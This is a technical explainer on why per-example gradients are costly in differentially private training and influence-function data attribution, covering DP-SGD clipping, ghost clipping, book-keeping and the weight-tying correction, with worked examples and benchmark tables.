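# The computational cost of per-example gradients in private training and data attribution

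## Why batched training does not keep the gradient of each example

A neural network learns by adjusting its parameters, the numbers (billions of them in a large language model) that determine its output. People who train or audit a network often want to make claims about single training examples. A hospital may want to promise that a model reveals almost nothing about any one patient's record. Differentially private training supports this kind of promise by limiting what a model can reveal about one example. A safety researcher may want to know which documents caused some bad behaviour in a model. Influence functions help with this by estimating how much each example shaped a given output.

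Private training and data attribution both start from the *per-example gradient*, the gradient of the loss on one training example. Ordinary training computes only the sum of these gradients over a group of examples, and deep learning hardware and software have developed around computing that sum. This mismatch accounts for much of the computation and memory that both methods need, and for many of the approximations they use.

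### Loss, gradient and batch

The *loss* measures how wrong the network's output is on an example. For a language model, it is usually the negative log-probability the model assigns to the actual text. The *gradient* of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. Training moves the parameters a small step in the direction opposite to the gradient, computes a new gradient, and repeats.

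Software computes gradients by *backpropagation*. A forward pass runs the example through the network's layers to compute the loss, and a backward pass then goes from the last layer to the first. As *BackPACK* (Dangel, Kunstner and Hennig, 2019) describes it, each layer receives the gradient of the loss with respect to its own output. From this it computes the gradient for its parameters, which training uses, and the gradient for its input, which it passes to the layer before it.

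Practitioners compute each training step on a *batch* of perhaps a few dozen to a few thousand examples, as a compromise between using the whole dataset and using a single example. Using the whole dataset yields only one update per pass over the data and requires keeping the intermediate values of every example in memory at once. Single-example steps are noisy, and they lose the speed of large matrix multiplications, as *Detailed Derivation of The Backpropagation Algorithm* (2026) points out, because the computer handles one column of numbers at a time instead of many. The update uses the *batch gradient*, which is the sum or average of the per-example gradients in the batch.

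### The sum inside one matrix product

Most of a language model's parameters are in linear layers, which multiply their input by a matrix of weights. A linear layer with d inputs and r outputs has an r × d weight matrix W. For a batch of B examples, the inputs form the rows of a B × d matrix X, and the layer's output is Y = XWᵀ. The backward pass computes a matrix G of the same shape as Y, whose row b is the gradient of example b's loss with respect to the layer's output.

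For a single example with input x and output gradient g, the weight gradient is the outer product gxᵀ, a grid in which entry (i, j) is the i-th output gradient times the j-th input. The batch gradient adds up B such grids:

∇W = g₁x₁ᵀ + g₂x₂ᵀ + … + g_B x_Bᵀ = GᵀX

The right-hand side is one matrix product, and a GPU executes it as one operation. For each entry (i, j), the GPU multiplies each example's two numbers and adds the product to a running total. It writes only the final total to memory, so later steps cannot recover any single example's contribution. For text, *FlashDP* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) writes the same gradient as a sum over the examples and over the tokens (word pieces) within each example.

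So the per-example gradients are implicit in every backward pass but, as Dangel and colleagues put it, not directly accessible. *Efficient Computation of Hessian Matrices in TensorFlow* (2019) demonstrates this on a toy regression with four weights and two examples. Google's TensorFlow library returned the correct gradient for either example alone, but only the sum of the two gradients when given both examples. PyTorch, the other widely used library, also exposes only the aggregate, according to the *Guide to grad samplers* in the documentation of Opacus, Meta's library for private training.

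Some networks have no per-example gradients to recover. Batch normalisation, a common layer in image models, rescales each example using statistics of the whole batch, so one example's loss depends on the other examples. The Opacus library does not train models that contain this layer, as Yousefpour, Shilov and colleagues (2021) explain in *Opacus*.

### What it costs to keep the terms apart

Skipping the sum hardly changes the amount of arithmetic. The layer described above needs B × r × d multiplications whether or not the GPU adds the results together. In *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations*, Goodfellow (2015) counted the operations for a whole network and found the same order of growth for the batch gradient and for per-example gradients. Computing both roughly doubles the total. That would be tolerable, but the slowdown in practice is often much greater.

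Computing the products separately is slow because it writes B × r × d numbers to memory, instead of the r × d that the summed product writes. Suppose d and r are both 4,096, B is 256, and each example supplies one input vector. Either way, the GPU performs about 4.3 billion multiplications. The summed version reads 2.1 million numbers and writes 16.8 million, so it does more than 200 multiplications for every number moved. The separate version writes 4.3 billion numbers, about one for each multiplication. GPUs multiply far faster than they exchange data with their main memory, so most of the arithmetic hardware is idle in the separate version. Long texts reduce this problem because each example's product then includes a sum over its tokens and reuses more of the data it reads, but the output is still B times as large.

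When private training stores per-example gradients explicitly, the GPU has to read and write them repeatedly. According to Wang and colleagues, it writes every gradient to main memory, reads them all back to compute their lengths, reads them again to rescale them, writes the rescaled versions, and only then adds them up. The gradients also take up more memory. For a layer with L parameters and a batch of B examples, Yousefpour and colleagues calculate that ordinary training stores L numbers for the gradient, while private training stores B × L. For linear layers, they measured peak memory up to 129 times that of ordinary training.

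An alternative is to feed the network one example at a time in a loop, which requires holding only one gradient. But this replaces every matrix-matrix product with B matrix-vector products, which can be much slower. In benchmarks by Yousefpour and colleagues on a small classifier of handwritten digits, ordinary PyTorch took 5.82 seconds per pass over the data at a batch size of 16 and 0.11 seconds at 2,048. PyVacy, a private-training library built on the one-at-a-time loop, took about 110 seconds at every batch size, which is a thousand times as long as PyTorch at 2,048. The digit classifier has only 26,010 parameters, and a network that small uses very little of a GPU's capacity on a single example. The gap was smaller, about 240-fold, on an image network of about 605,000 parameters.

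Better software can bring the speed of private training much closer to that of ordinary training. Subramani, Vadivelu and Kamath (2020), in *Enabling Fast Differentially Private SGD via Just-in-Time Compilation and Vectorization*, collected reports of private training running 10 to 100 times slower than ordinary training. They suggested that machine learning frameworks were too optimised for computing the batch average. By compiling the whole computation and processing the examples in parallel, they reduced the time for a small fully connected network to 0.21 seconds per pass, against 0.20 without privacy. The gains have been smaller for larger models. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide, still described per-example gradients as generally the slowest part of private training.

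Rodriguez Beltran, Tobaben and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient and Scalable Implementation of Differentially Private Deep Learning*, timed each stage on an Nvidia A100 GPU, with the same number of examples on the chip in both cases:

| Stage | Ordinary PyTorch (ms) | Opacus, per-example gradients (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | 81 | 102 |
| Backward pass | 164 | 681 |
| Clipping and accumulation | 0 | 27 |
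| Optimiser step | 38 | 100 |

The profiler adds some waiting time to all of these timings, so the proportions are more informative than the milliseconds. The backward pass accounts for most of the increase. Memory limits add a little more, because they force smaller batches, which use the GPU less fully. For an image model of 87 million parameters, the largest batch that fitted on the 40 GB GPU fell from 268 examples to 35.

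### Differential privacy and DP-SGD

Why would anyone pay this price? For private training the answer lies in the definition of the guarantee. Differential privacy is a property of a randomised procedure (here, the whole training run) and not of the particular model that comes out. Call two datasets adjacent if one contains exactly one example more than the other. A procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of adjacent datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outcomes,

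Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

S might be the set of all models that complete a certain prompt with Alice's phone number. If ε is 0.1, the probability of getting such a model with Alice's record in the data is at most 1.11 times the probability without it, plus δ. At ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, and at ε = 8 it is nearly 3,000. δ is a small allowance for cases in which the ε bound fails. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, prefer it to be below one divided by the number of examples. Together, ε and δ form the *privacy budget*. They are upper bounds that hold only for the stated notion of adjacency, as *Beyond Membership* (2025) stresses. For example, a guarantee about adding or removing one document does not directly cover a person who wrote fifty.

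One could try to train normally and add noise to the finished parameters. Abadi and colleagues rejected this because nobody has a useful, tight description of how the final parameters depend on any one example. The noise would have to cover the worst case, and it would ruin the model. They control each example's effect during training instead, with differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or *DP-SGD*. Each step runs as follows:

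1. Draw a random batch, letting each example in independently with a fixed probability.
2. Compute the gradient g of each example in the batch.
3. *Clip* each gradient: replace g with g / max(1, ‖g‖/C), where ‖g‖ is the gradient's length and C is a fixed threshold. A gradient no longer than C stays as it is, and a longer one shrinks to length C without changing direction.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum. The number σ is the *noise multiplier*.
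5. Divide by the expected batch size and move the parameters against the result.

A separate calculation, the privacy accountant, converts σ, the sampling probability and the number of steps into a total ε and δ.

Once each example's gradient is clipped, adding or removing any one example changes the sum by at most C, so noise proportional to C can hide the change. Ordinary training often clips too, for stability, but it only needs to clip the average, which is one fast operation on one vector.

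DP-SGD cannot take that shortcut because it clips each example's gradient before summing. Suppose a model has two parameters, the clipping threshold C is 1, and a batch contains two examples with gradients (3, 4) and (0, −1). The batch sum is (3, 3). The first gradient has length 5, so clipping shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8). The second has length 1, so clipping leaves it unchanged. The clipped sum is (0.6, −0.2).

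Another batch, with gradients (3, 3) and (0, 0), has the same batch sum, (3, 3), but its clipped sum is about (0.71, 0.71). The clipped sum therefore cannot be computed from the batch sum alone. Each gradient has to be clipped before the addition, and clipping it requires its length.

Clipping the batch sum would still offer some privacy, because two vectors of length at most C differ by at most 2C, which bounds the effect of any one example. But the whole batch would then contribute a signal of length at most C, whereas 256 separately clipped gradients that point the same way can add up to a length of 256C, with no more noise. Some schemes average the gradients of a few examples before clipping. Subramani and colleagues note that these schemes need extra noise for the same guarantee and generally give significantly worse accuracy.

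Per-example clipping also affects learning because it can change the direction of the average gradient. In the first batch above, the second coordinate changed sign, from 3 to −0.2. Abadi and colleagues warn that if the threshold C is too small, the average clipped gradient can point in a very different direction from the true gradient. A larger C adds more noise, since the noise scales with C. In practice, they suggest setting C to the median length of the unclipped gradients.

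### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate how a model's output would change if a given training example were removed. Retraining the model without that example would measure the change directly, but repeating this for every example is impractical for a large model. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought a method from classical statistics to modern machine learning that avoids the retraining. The method gives a training example z a little extra weight in the training loss and calculates how fast the best parameters change as that weight increases from zero.

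At the best parameters θ the gradient of the average training loss is zero. An extra weight w on z adds a push of w∇L(z, θ), where L is the loss. The parameters shift until the curvature of the training loss balances this push, which to first order happens at a shift of −wH⁻¹∇L(z, θ). Let f be the quantity of interest, such as the loss on a test example or the log-probability of a particular answer. The choice of f is the *query*. Its rate of change is the influence of z:

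I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The factor on the right, ∇L(z, θ), is the per-example gradient, which measures how the loss on z changes with the parameters. H is the *curvature matrix*, the second derivatives of the average training loss. Multiplying by its inverse converts the gradient into a change in the parameters. For a gradient of a given size, this change is large in directions where the average loss curves little and small where it curves sharply, because moving there would quickly raise the loss on the other examples. The factor ∇f(θ) then converts the change in the parameters into a change in the query. The minus sign appears because training moves the parameters against the gradient. Removing z from n examples corresponds to w = −1/n, so some papers, including *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026),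 drop the minus sign and score the effect of removal.

The derivation assumes a smooth, strictly convex loss and parameters at its exact minimum. Neural networks satisfy neither condition, and H may not have an inverse. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) therefore replaces H with a related matrix that never has negative curvature and adds a small constant λ to its diagonal, which is called damping. The resulting score estimates something slightly different from the effect of retraining.

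The two batches from the clipping example show the same problem for data attribution. Let H be the identity matrix, and let f, the loss on a test example, have gradient (1, 1). In the first batch, the gradients (3, 4) and (0, −1) have influences of −7 and +1, so extra weight on the first example lowers the test loss and extra weight on the second raises it. In the second batch, the gradients (3, 3) and (0, 0) have influences of −6 and 0. The influences total −6 in both batches. The batch gradient gives only this total, but attribution requires each example's share of it.

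Koh and Liang first compute the vector v = H⁻¹∇f(θ), where H is the curvature matrix, and then take the inner product of v with each training gradient. This order lets them do the hard step, which involves H, once per query instead of once per example, but they must still compute a gradient for every candidate example. Grosse and colleagues, who worked with models of up to 52 billion parameters, estimated that searching a whole pretraining corpus this way would cost as much as pretraining. They put that cost in the millions of dollars and estimated that a straightforward implementation would incur it again for every query.

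### Lengths, sums and inner products

Gradients of a large model take up too much space to save for every example and reuse. A gradient has one entry per parameter, and each entry takes two bytes in half precision, so a single gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model occupies 16 GB, as Heo and colleagues point out. A 40 GB GPU could hold two of them, with no room left for the model. A batch of 256 would need about 4 terabytes, and a million training examples would need 16 petabytes. Keeping the gradients on disk would not save time either, since Grosse and colleagues found that loading a large model's gradient from disk takes longer than computing it again.

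Neither private training nor data attribution makes much use of the full gradient vector. DP-SGD needs only the length of each example's gradient to bound that example's effect, as *Private Ad Modeling with DP-SGD* (2022) notes. Given these lengths, the sum of the clipped gradients is an ordinary batch gradient with each example's loss weighted by min(1, C/‖g‖), so standard backpropagation can compute it in the usual large matrix products. Goodfellow had already shown how to compute the lengths from a layer's inputs and output gradients without forming the per-example gradients, and what is now called ghost clipping is based on this idea.

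An influence score needs one inner product per example for each query, between the example's gradient and a vector v computed from the query. An approximation such as EK-FAC can supply v, and the software can then compute the inner product layer by layer during the backward pass, discarding each layer's gradient after use. If there will be many queries, random projection can shrink each example's gradient to a short vector that roughly preserves the inner products. In each case, the software stores a few numbers per example, or at most a short vector, instead of the 16 GB.

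## Clipping each example's gradient, with and without storing it

A DP-SGD step needs only the sum of its training examples' clipped gradients. Several methods compute the same sum, apart from rounding, but they differ in how much of each per-example gradient the GPU has to hold at once. Some store the whole gradient, and others store one layer of it at a time. Ghost clipping avoids forming per-example gradients in the large linear layers.

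Memory matters more here than in ordinary training because private training works best with large batches. DP-SGD adds its noise once per step, so a larger batch spreads the noise over more examples. Li, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners*, found that larger batches almost always gave better models for a given privacy budget and number of updates. A batch of several thousand examples rarely fits on one GPU, so software splits the *logical batch* (all the examples that contribute to one update) into *physical batches* that the GPU processes one at a time. It clips and sums the gradients in each physical batch, keeps a running total, and adds the noise at the end. The split does not change the update. But a small physical batch leaves much of the GPU idle, so a method that saves memory often saves time too, by allowing larger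 physical batches.

### Storing every gradient

The simplest method uses a physical batch of one. The framework returns the gradient of a single example, and the program clips it and adds it to the total. This works for any network whose loss separates by example and needs no layer-specific code, so it is a good reference for testing faster methods. But this is the loop that took a thousand times as long as ordinary training on the small digit classifier.

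Clipping the average gradient of a small group is faster than clipping each example's gradient, but it needs more noise. *Private Ad Modeling with DP-SGD* reports that the noise must grow in proportion to the group size, so groups of eight need eight times the noise. Moderately sized groups still improved accuracy on an advertising dataset, possibly because opposing gradients cancelled in the average, so clipping distorted the result less. Researchers call this method "microbatching", but some also use the word for simply dividing a logical batch into smaller pieces, which is harmless. Anyone reviewing a training script therefore has to check whether it clips before or after averaging.

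Opacus computes a whole batch of per-example gradients in parallel. It does this with *hooks*, functions that PyTorch runs when a layer finishes its forward or backward computation. The forward hook saves the layer's inputs. The backward hook receives the gradients of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs and multiplies them by the saved inputs, separately for each example. Opacus needs a separate rule for each type of layer, because a convolution combines its inputs and weights differently from a linear layer.

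JAX, Google's library for numerical computing, needs no such rules. The programmer writes the loss for one example, and JAX derives a function that computes the loss's gradient. A transformation called `vmap` then makes this function handle many examples in parallel, and a compiler optimises the result for the GPU. Because JAX differentiates the loss as the programmer wrote it, the gradients are correct even if the network uses the same weights in several places.

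Both approaches still produce a full gradient for each example. PyTorch's *Enabling Fast Gradient Clipping and Ghost Clipping in Opacus* measured how this affects memory use in a two-layer network whose parameters occupy 62.5 MB. With 32 examples, an ordinary backward pass increased memory use by 62.5 MB, and a backward pass that stored each example's gradient increased it by 3,663 MB. The 32 gradients account for 2,000 MB, and temporary copies probably account for most of the rest.

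### Clipping with a second backward pass

Once a program knows the length ‖gᵢ‖ of each example's gradient, it can compute the sum of the clipped gradients with an ordinary backward pass by weighting each example's loss by cᵢ = min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖), where C is the maximum length allowed. For the gradients (3, 4) and (0, −1) with C = 1, the weights are 0.2 and 1, and the clipped sum is (0.6, −0.2).

The software must treat each cᵢ as a constant. The length ‖gᵢ‖ depends on the parameters, so differentiating through it would add second-derivative terms to the result, and the bound on each example's contribution would no longer hold.

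Lee and Kifer (2021), in *Scaling up Differentially Private Deep Learning with Fast Per-Example Gradient Clipping*, find the lengths with a first backward pass that works one layer at a time. Their method is called *fast gradient clipping*. The squared length of a gradient is the sum of the squared lengths of its parts, so the program can form one layer's per-example gradients, record their lengths and discard them before moving on to the next layer. If an example's gradient has length 3 in one layer, 4 in another and 12 in a third, its total length is √(9 + 16 + 144) = 13. A second backward pass, with the weighted losses, then gives the clipped sum. The forward pass does not have to run again, but the software must keep its intermediate values until the second backward pass has used them.

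The GPU now holds per-example gradients for only one layer at a time. This saves the most memory in networks with many layers of similar size. But a language model's embedding layer, which stores a vector for every token in the vocabulary, can be far larger than its other layers. In GPT-2, a language model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and vectors of 768 numbers, the embedding gradients of ten examples take up about 1.5 GB, according to Li and colleagues.

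### Ghost clipping

Li and colleagues removed the need to form per-example gradients for even one layer, so they named their method *ghost clipping*. Goodfellow's formula covers layers that receive one input vector per example, and ghost clipping extends it to text, where a layer receives one vector per token.

Take a linear layer with d inputs and r outputs, and one example with T tokens. Let A be the T × d matrix whose rows are the layer's inputs at each token, and let G be the T × r matrix of output gradients. The example's weight gradient is GᵀA, which has r × d entries. Its squared length is the sum of the squares of those entries:

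‖GᵀA‖² = Σᵢⱼ (Σₜ GₜᵢAₜⱼ)²

Each square is a product of two sums over tokens, so write one with the index s and the other with t. Adding over i and j first then gives

‖GᵀA‖² = Σₛₜ (Σᵢ GₛᵢGₜᵢ)(Σⱼ AₛⱼAₜⱼ) = Σₛₜ (GGᵀ)ₛₜ(AAᵀ)ₛₜ

The matrices GGᵀ and AAᵀ are both T × T. Each entry of GGᵀ is the inner product of two tokens' output gradients, and each entry of AAᵀ is the inner product of two tokens' inputs. The program multiplies the two matrices entry by entry and adds up the results, without computing the r × d gradient.

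To check the formula on a small case, suppose an example has two tokens with inputs (1, 2) and (0, 1) and output gradients (1, 0) and (1, 1). The weight gradient has rows (1, 3) and (0, 1), so its squared length is 1 + 9 + 0 + 1 = 11. The inner products of the inputs are 5 for the first token with itself, 2 for the pair and 1 for the second token with itself. The inner products of the output gradients, in the same order, are 1, 1 and 2. The pair counts twice, so the sum is 5×1 + 2×(2×1) + 1×2 = 11. A program that left out the pair would get 7 and clip the example too little.

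For a single token, the formula reduces to Goodfellow's, in which the squared length is ‖g‖²‖x‖², the product of the squared lengths of the output gradient and the input. In an embedding layer, each input is a vector with a 1 at the position of the current token and 0 everywhere else. An entry of AAᵀ is therefore 1 if two positions hold the same token and 0 otherwise, which simplifies the calculation further. Biases and normalisation layers have so few parameters that storing their per-example gradients takes little memory.

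In the test on the two-layer network, ghost clipping increased memory use by only 63 MB in its first backward pass, against 3,663 MB for stored gradients. PyTorch also compared the methods on BERT, a language model with more than 100 million parameters. The test fine-tuned the last three layers, about 7.6 million parameters, on a 16 GB GPU. The table gives peak memory and time per iteration:

| Batch size | Ordinary training | Stored gradients | Fast gradient clipping | Ghost clipping |
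|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.24 GB, 0.15 s | 1.14 GB, 0.21 s | 0.91 GB, 0.21 s | 0.36 GB, 0.21 s |
| 128 | 1.04 GB, 0.55 s | 4.55 GB, 0.68 s | 3.6 GB, 0.75 s | 1.32 GB, 0.67 s |
| 512 | 5.27 GB, 2.1 s | out of memory | out of memory | 5.27 GB, 2.5 s |
| 1,024 | 12.7 GB, 4.2 s | out of memory | out of memory | 12.7 GB, 5.0 s |

Ghost clipping used about as much memory as ordinary training at the larger batch sizes. The times are less informative because most of the network was frozen, and the forward pass, which is the same for every method, took up most of each iteration.

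Li and colleagues tested the harder case of training all the parameters. Ghost clipping used about a third as much memory as Opacus. On a 24 GB GPU, neither Opacus nor JAX could train GPT-2-large, the second-largest version of the model, even one example at a time. Ghost clipping could train it, and it processed examples about 10% faster than Lee and Kifer's method. On smaller models, ghost clipping was only slightly faster than Opacus because its second backward pass took up much of the time that the larger batches saved.

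The second backward pass can also add almost no time. *Private Ad Modeling with DP-SGD* timed a click-prediction model built from embedding and linear layers. At a batch size of 32, ordinary training ran 62.7 steps per second, ghost clipping 28.6 and stored gradients 7.5. Storing gradients ran out of memory at a batch size of 64. At 1,024, ghost clipping ran 14.1 steps per second against 14.2 for ordinary training, and it could still handle batches of 524,288. Because the extra backward pass made no measurable difference at 1,024, backward passes were probably not the bottleneck in this model, so the result is weak evidence about large transformers.

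### Choosing between ghost clipping and explicit gradients

Ghost clipping is not always cheaper. Its two matrices have 2T² entries per example and the explicit gradient has r × d, so ghost clipping uses less memory when

T < √(rd/2)

For a layer with 2,048 inputs and 8,192 outputs, the explicit gradient has 16.8 million entries and the two methods break even at about 2,900 tokens. The break-even point for arithmetic comes earlier. Computing the two T × T matrices takes T²(r + d) multiplications, and computing the explicit gradient takes T × r × d, so ghost clipping does less work only below rd/(r + d) tokens, about 1,640 for this layer. (A program can lower the cost of ghost clipping by using the symmetry of the two matrices, which the count ignores.) For one example and this one layer:

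| Tokens | Ghost clipping: numbers stored | Explicit: numbers stored | Ghost clipping: multiplications | Explicit: multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.03 million | 16.8 million | 0.17 billion | 2.1 billion |
| 1,024 | 2.1 million | 16.8 million | 10.7 billion | 17.2 billion |
| 2,896 | 16.8 million | 16.8 million | 85.9 billion | 48.6 billion |
| 8,192 | 134 million | 16.8 million | 687 billion | 137 billion |

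Fine-tuning on texts of at most a few hundred tokens is well within the range where ghost clipping needs less memory and arithmetic than computing each example's gradient explicitly. At 8,192 tokens, ghost clipping needs eight times the memory and five times the arithmetic of the explicit method. When both methods need too much memory or arithmetic, random projections can estimate the gradients' lengths instead.

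Image networks can run into the problem much sooner. A convolution applies the same small set of weights at every position of an image, so it behaves like a linear layer with one "token" per position. A first layer with 64 outputs that reads 3 × 3 patches of a 224 × 224 colour image has 27 × 64 = 1,728 weights but 50,176 positions. Ghost clipping would store 5 billion numbers per example for this layer, about 20 GB in single precision, while the explicit gradient has only 1,728. A later layer in the same network might have 2.4 million weights and 196 positions, so ghost clipping would store about 77,000 numbers, a thirtieth of the size of the explicit gradient.

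In *Scalable and Efficient Training of Large Convolutional Neural Networks with Differential Privacy*, Bu, Mao and Xu therefore let the software choose between the two options for each layer. Their method, *mixed ghost clipping*, compares 2T² with r × d and uses the option with the smaller value. Both options give the same gradient length, so the choice doesn't affect the trained model. They reported that the method used 1 to 10% more memory than ordinary training and took less than twice as long. On VGG19, a large convolutional network, the method was three times as fast as Opacus and allowed a batch 18 times as large.

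### Book-keeping

Mixed ghost clipping still needs two backward passes. Bu later worked with other colleagues on a method called *book-keeping*, which needs only one.

In ordinary training, a linear layer requires three matrix products of the same size, one in the forward pass and two in the backward pass (for the weight gradient and the input gradient). A second full backward pass repeats the last two, for a total of five, so training should take about 5/3 as long, not counting the time to compute the gradient lengths.

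Most of the second pass repeats work that the first has already done. Weighting an example's loss by cᵢ multiplies all of its output gradients, in every layer, by the same number cᵢ. The program does not need to send the weighted loss back through the network to find them. It can save the output gradients during the first pass and multiply them by cᵢ once it knows the lengths. One matrix product per layer then gives the clipped sum of the weight gradients:

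Σᵢ cᵢGᵢᵀAᵢ

The first pass computes gradients only for the inputs, because weight gradients would be useless before clipping. The total is therefore three products again, plus the arithmetic for the lengths. For the layer in the table, finding the lengths adds about 3% to the arithmetic at 128 tokens and about 21% at 1,024. The developers report that this method takes about 1.1 times as long as ordinary training, compared with roughly 2 times for ghost clipping on models such as GPT-2.

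This takes some extra memory, because the program has to keep the output gradients until it has computed every example's total gradient length. For the same layer, they come to 8.4 million numbers per example at 1,024 tokens, half the size of the explicit gradient. Ordinary training discards them as soon as it finishes with the layer. *Zero Redundancy Distributed Learning with Differential Privacy* (Bu, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes ghost clipping and book-keeping as efficient on one GPU but needing further changes for models split across several GPUs.

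### An independent comparison

Many of these figures come from the methods' developers, who each used their own models and hardware. Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues compared the methods under the same conditions. They fine-tuned all the parameters of two families of image models: vision transformers, which treat image patches like tokens, and ResNets, which are convolutional. They measured how many examples each implementation processed per second on two types of Nvidia GPU, the V100 and the newer A100, and the largest physical batch that fit in memory.

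When Opacus stored each example's gradient, private training was 2.6 to 3.2 times slower than ordinary training for the vision transformers and 4 to 8 times slower for the ResNets. Ghost clipping and related methods roughly halved this slowdown, and they reduced memory use even more. On the A100, ghost clipping raised the largest physical batch that fit in memory for the 87-million-parameter transformer from 35 examples to 257, close to the 268 that fit with ordinary training.

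Mixed ghost clipping performed the same as plain ghost clipping on the vision transformers, as expected from the formula. A model that divides a 224-pixel image into 16-pixel patches has 197 positions, so the two matrices together hold about 78,000 numbers. Even the smallest weight matrix in each of its transformer blocks has about 590,000 entries, so the mixed method uses ghost clipping for all of them.

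The comparison also supports the claim that the methods compute the same update. After two passes over the CIFAR-100 image dataset, the transformer reached 87.3% accuracy with stored gradients and 87.5% with either ghost clipping or book-keeping.

A direct JAX implementation that stored the gradients, without ghost clipping, was faster than Opacus at every batch size and about as fast as book-keeping for batches of up to 32 examples, although its timings varied much more from run to run. Its one serious weakness was that JAX has to recompile its code for each new batch size, and the random sampling assumed in the privacy calculation produces batches of varying size. The Helsinki group avoided this by always processing full physical batches and setting the surplus gradients to zero. This version had the highest throughput of any private implementation in their test, though they describe it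 overall as comparable to the efficient PyTorch methods. PyTorch's own compiler brought no improvement because it did not recognise Opacus's hooks and left them uncompiled.

A reduced-precision number format on the A100 also sped up private training of the small and medium transformers, but it helped the largest ones less and saved no memory. The group saw no significant loss of accuracy, but they warn that rounding can weaken a privacy guarantee because the proofs assume exact real numbers.

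*JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes a library for private training in JAX, explains that the library omits ghost clipping because it needs special code for each type of layer, requires two backward passes, and is hard to verify. Even without it, the library's throughput is often comparable to that of ordinary training. Verification matters because a program that computes the wrong gradient lengths still trains a working model and prints a value for ε. Li and colleagues found a related bug in another group's published code, where mishandled mixed precision had made private fine-tuning of the full model look much worse than it was. A team that uses ghost clipping can guard against such errors by comparing its gradient lengths with those from the one-example loop on a few batches.

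For a PyTorch user, ghost clipping is usually the better choice when memory is limited and the texts are not too long, and book-keeping is better still if it supports every layer in the model. Storing per-example gradients is still reasonable for small models, or when only a small share of the parameters is trainable. For layers that its ghost clipping does not cover, Opacus uses fast gradient clipping, which is also exact but can lose much of the memory saving because it must hold a full set of per-example gradients for that layer.

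### Weights that a network uses twice

Ghost clipping is exact as long as each set of weights belongs to one layer. Li and colleagues state this condition, but many language models violate it. A language model turns input tokens into vectors, and later turns its final vectors into scores for the next token. Each step uses a matrix with a row for every token in the vocabulary, and models such as GPT-2 save parameters by using the same matrix for both steps, which is called *weight tying*.

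The gradient for a tied matrix is the sum of two contributions, g_in from its use at the input and g_out from its use at the output. The squared length of this sum is

‖g_in + g_out‖² = ‖g_in‖² + ‖g_out‖² + 2⟨g_in, g_out⟩

where ⟨g_in, g_out⟩ is the inner product. A program that treats the two uses as separate layers adds up the first two terms and leaves out the third. If the contributions point in opposing directions, the true gradient is shorter than the program's estimate, and the program clips it more than necessary. That wastes some signal but does not harm privacy. If they point in similar directions, the estimate is too small and the program clips too little.

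With this estimate, a clipped gradient can have a length of up to √2 × C, about 41% over the threshold C. The true squared length of g_in + g_out is at most 2(‖g_in‖² + ‖g_out‖²), which is twice the estimate. The other layers add the same amount to both figures, so they can only reduce the ratio. The worst case occurs when the two contributions are equal and the rest of the gradient is zero. If both have length 5 and point the same way, the true length is 10 but the estimate is √50, about 7.07. With C = 1, the program divides the gradient by 7.07, which leaves a length of 1.41.

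The noise is then too small for the claimed guarantee. In the worst case, a run with noise multiplier σ has only the protection of a run with σ/√2 (about 0.71σ), and the true ε is higher than the reported one. The error can grow if a network reuses its weights more often. With k uses, a clipped gradient's length can reach √k × C, so a network that applied one block of weights 12 times could produce a gradient about 3.5 times the threshold. The error could also affect almost every example, because Li and colleagues got their best results with a threshold so small that it clipped almost every gradient, and clipping a gradient correctly requires an accurate length.

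In *Is Weight Tying Still Beneficial for Decoder-Only LLMs in Private Settings* (2026), El Mais, Chehab and colleagues added the missing cross term to ghost clipping and got the same accuracy as with stored gradients. But training DistilGPT2, a compact version of GPT-2 with 82 million parameters, took 877 minutes instead of 110. They write that they know of no way to compute the cross term without forming the gradients, and they conclude that weight tying largely cancels the advantage of ghost clipping.

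That conclusion is too pessimistic, because the identity behind ghost clipping also covers the cross term. Let xₛ be the input token at position s, and let uₛ be the gradient of the loss with respect to its vector. The input side adds uₛ to row xₛ of the tied matrix's gradient. On the output side, let hₜ be the model's final vector at position t and let qₜ be the list of gradients for the scores of all the tokens in the vocabulary. This side adds qₜ[w]hₜ to each row w. The two contributions overlap only in the rows of tokens that occur in the input, so

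⟨g_in, g_out⟩ = Σₛₜ qₜ[xₛ] × (uₛ · hₜ)

This is again a sum over pairs of positions. Computing it means looking up T² numbers that the backward pass has already computed and multiplying each by an inner product. For texts of 128 tokens and vectors of 768 numbers, the inner products take about 13 million multiplications per example, while forming the gradient for the output side alone would take about 4.9 billion. In effect, the tied matrix acts as one layer applied at 2T positions, and ghost clipping handles it like any other layer.

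A cruder fix avoids computing the cross term by doubling the two squared lengths before adding them to those of the other layers. The result is never smaller than the true squared length, so the guarantee holds, but the program will clip some examples more than it needs to.

El Mais and colleagues instead recommend giving the model two separate matrices that start identical and train independently. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 on three text classification tasks at ε = 3. On SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive, separate matrices raised accuracy under private training from 80.6% to 83.2% for DistilGPT2 and from 78.4% to 81.5% for GPT-2. The largest gain was 4.7 points, for GPT-2 on a question-answering task. With separate matrices, ghost clipping exactly matched the accuracy of training with stored gradients and cut peak memory from 14.3 to 4.7 GB for DistilGPT2 and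 from 19.0 to 6.8 GB for GPT-2.

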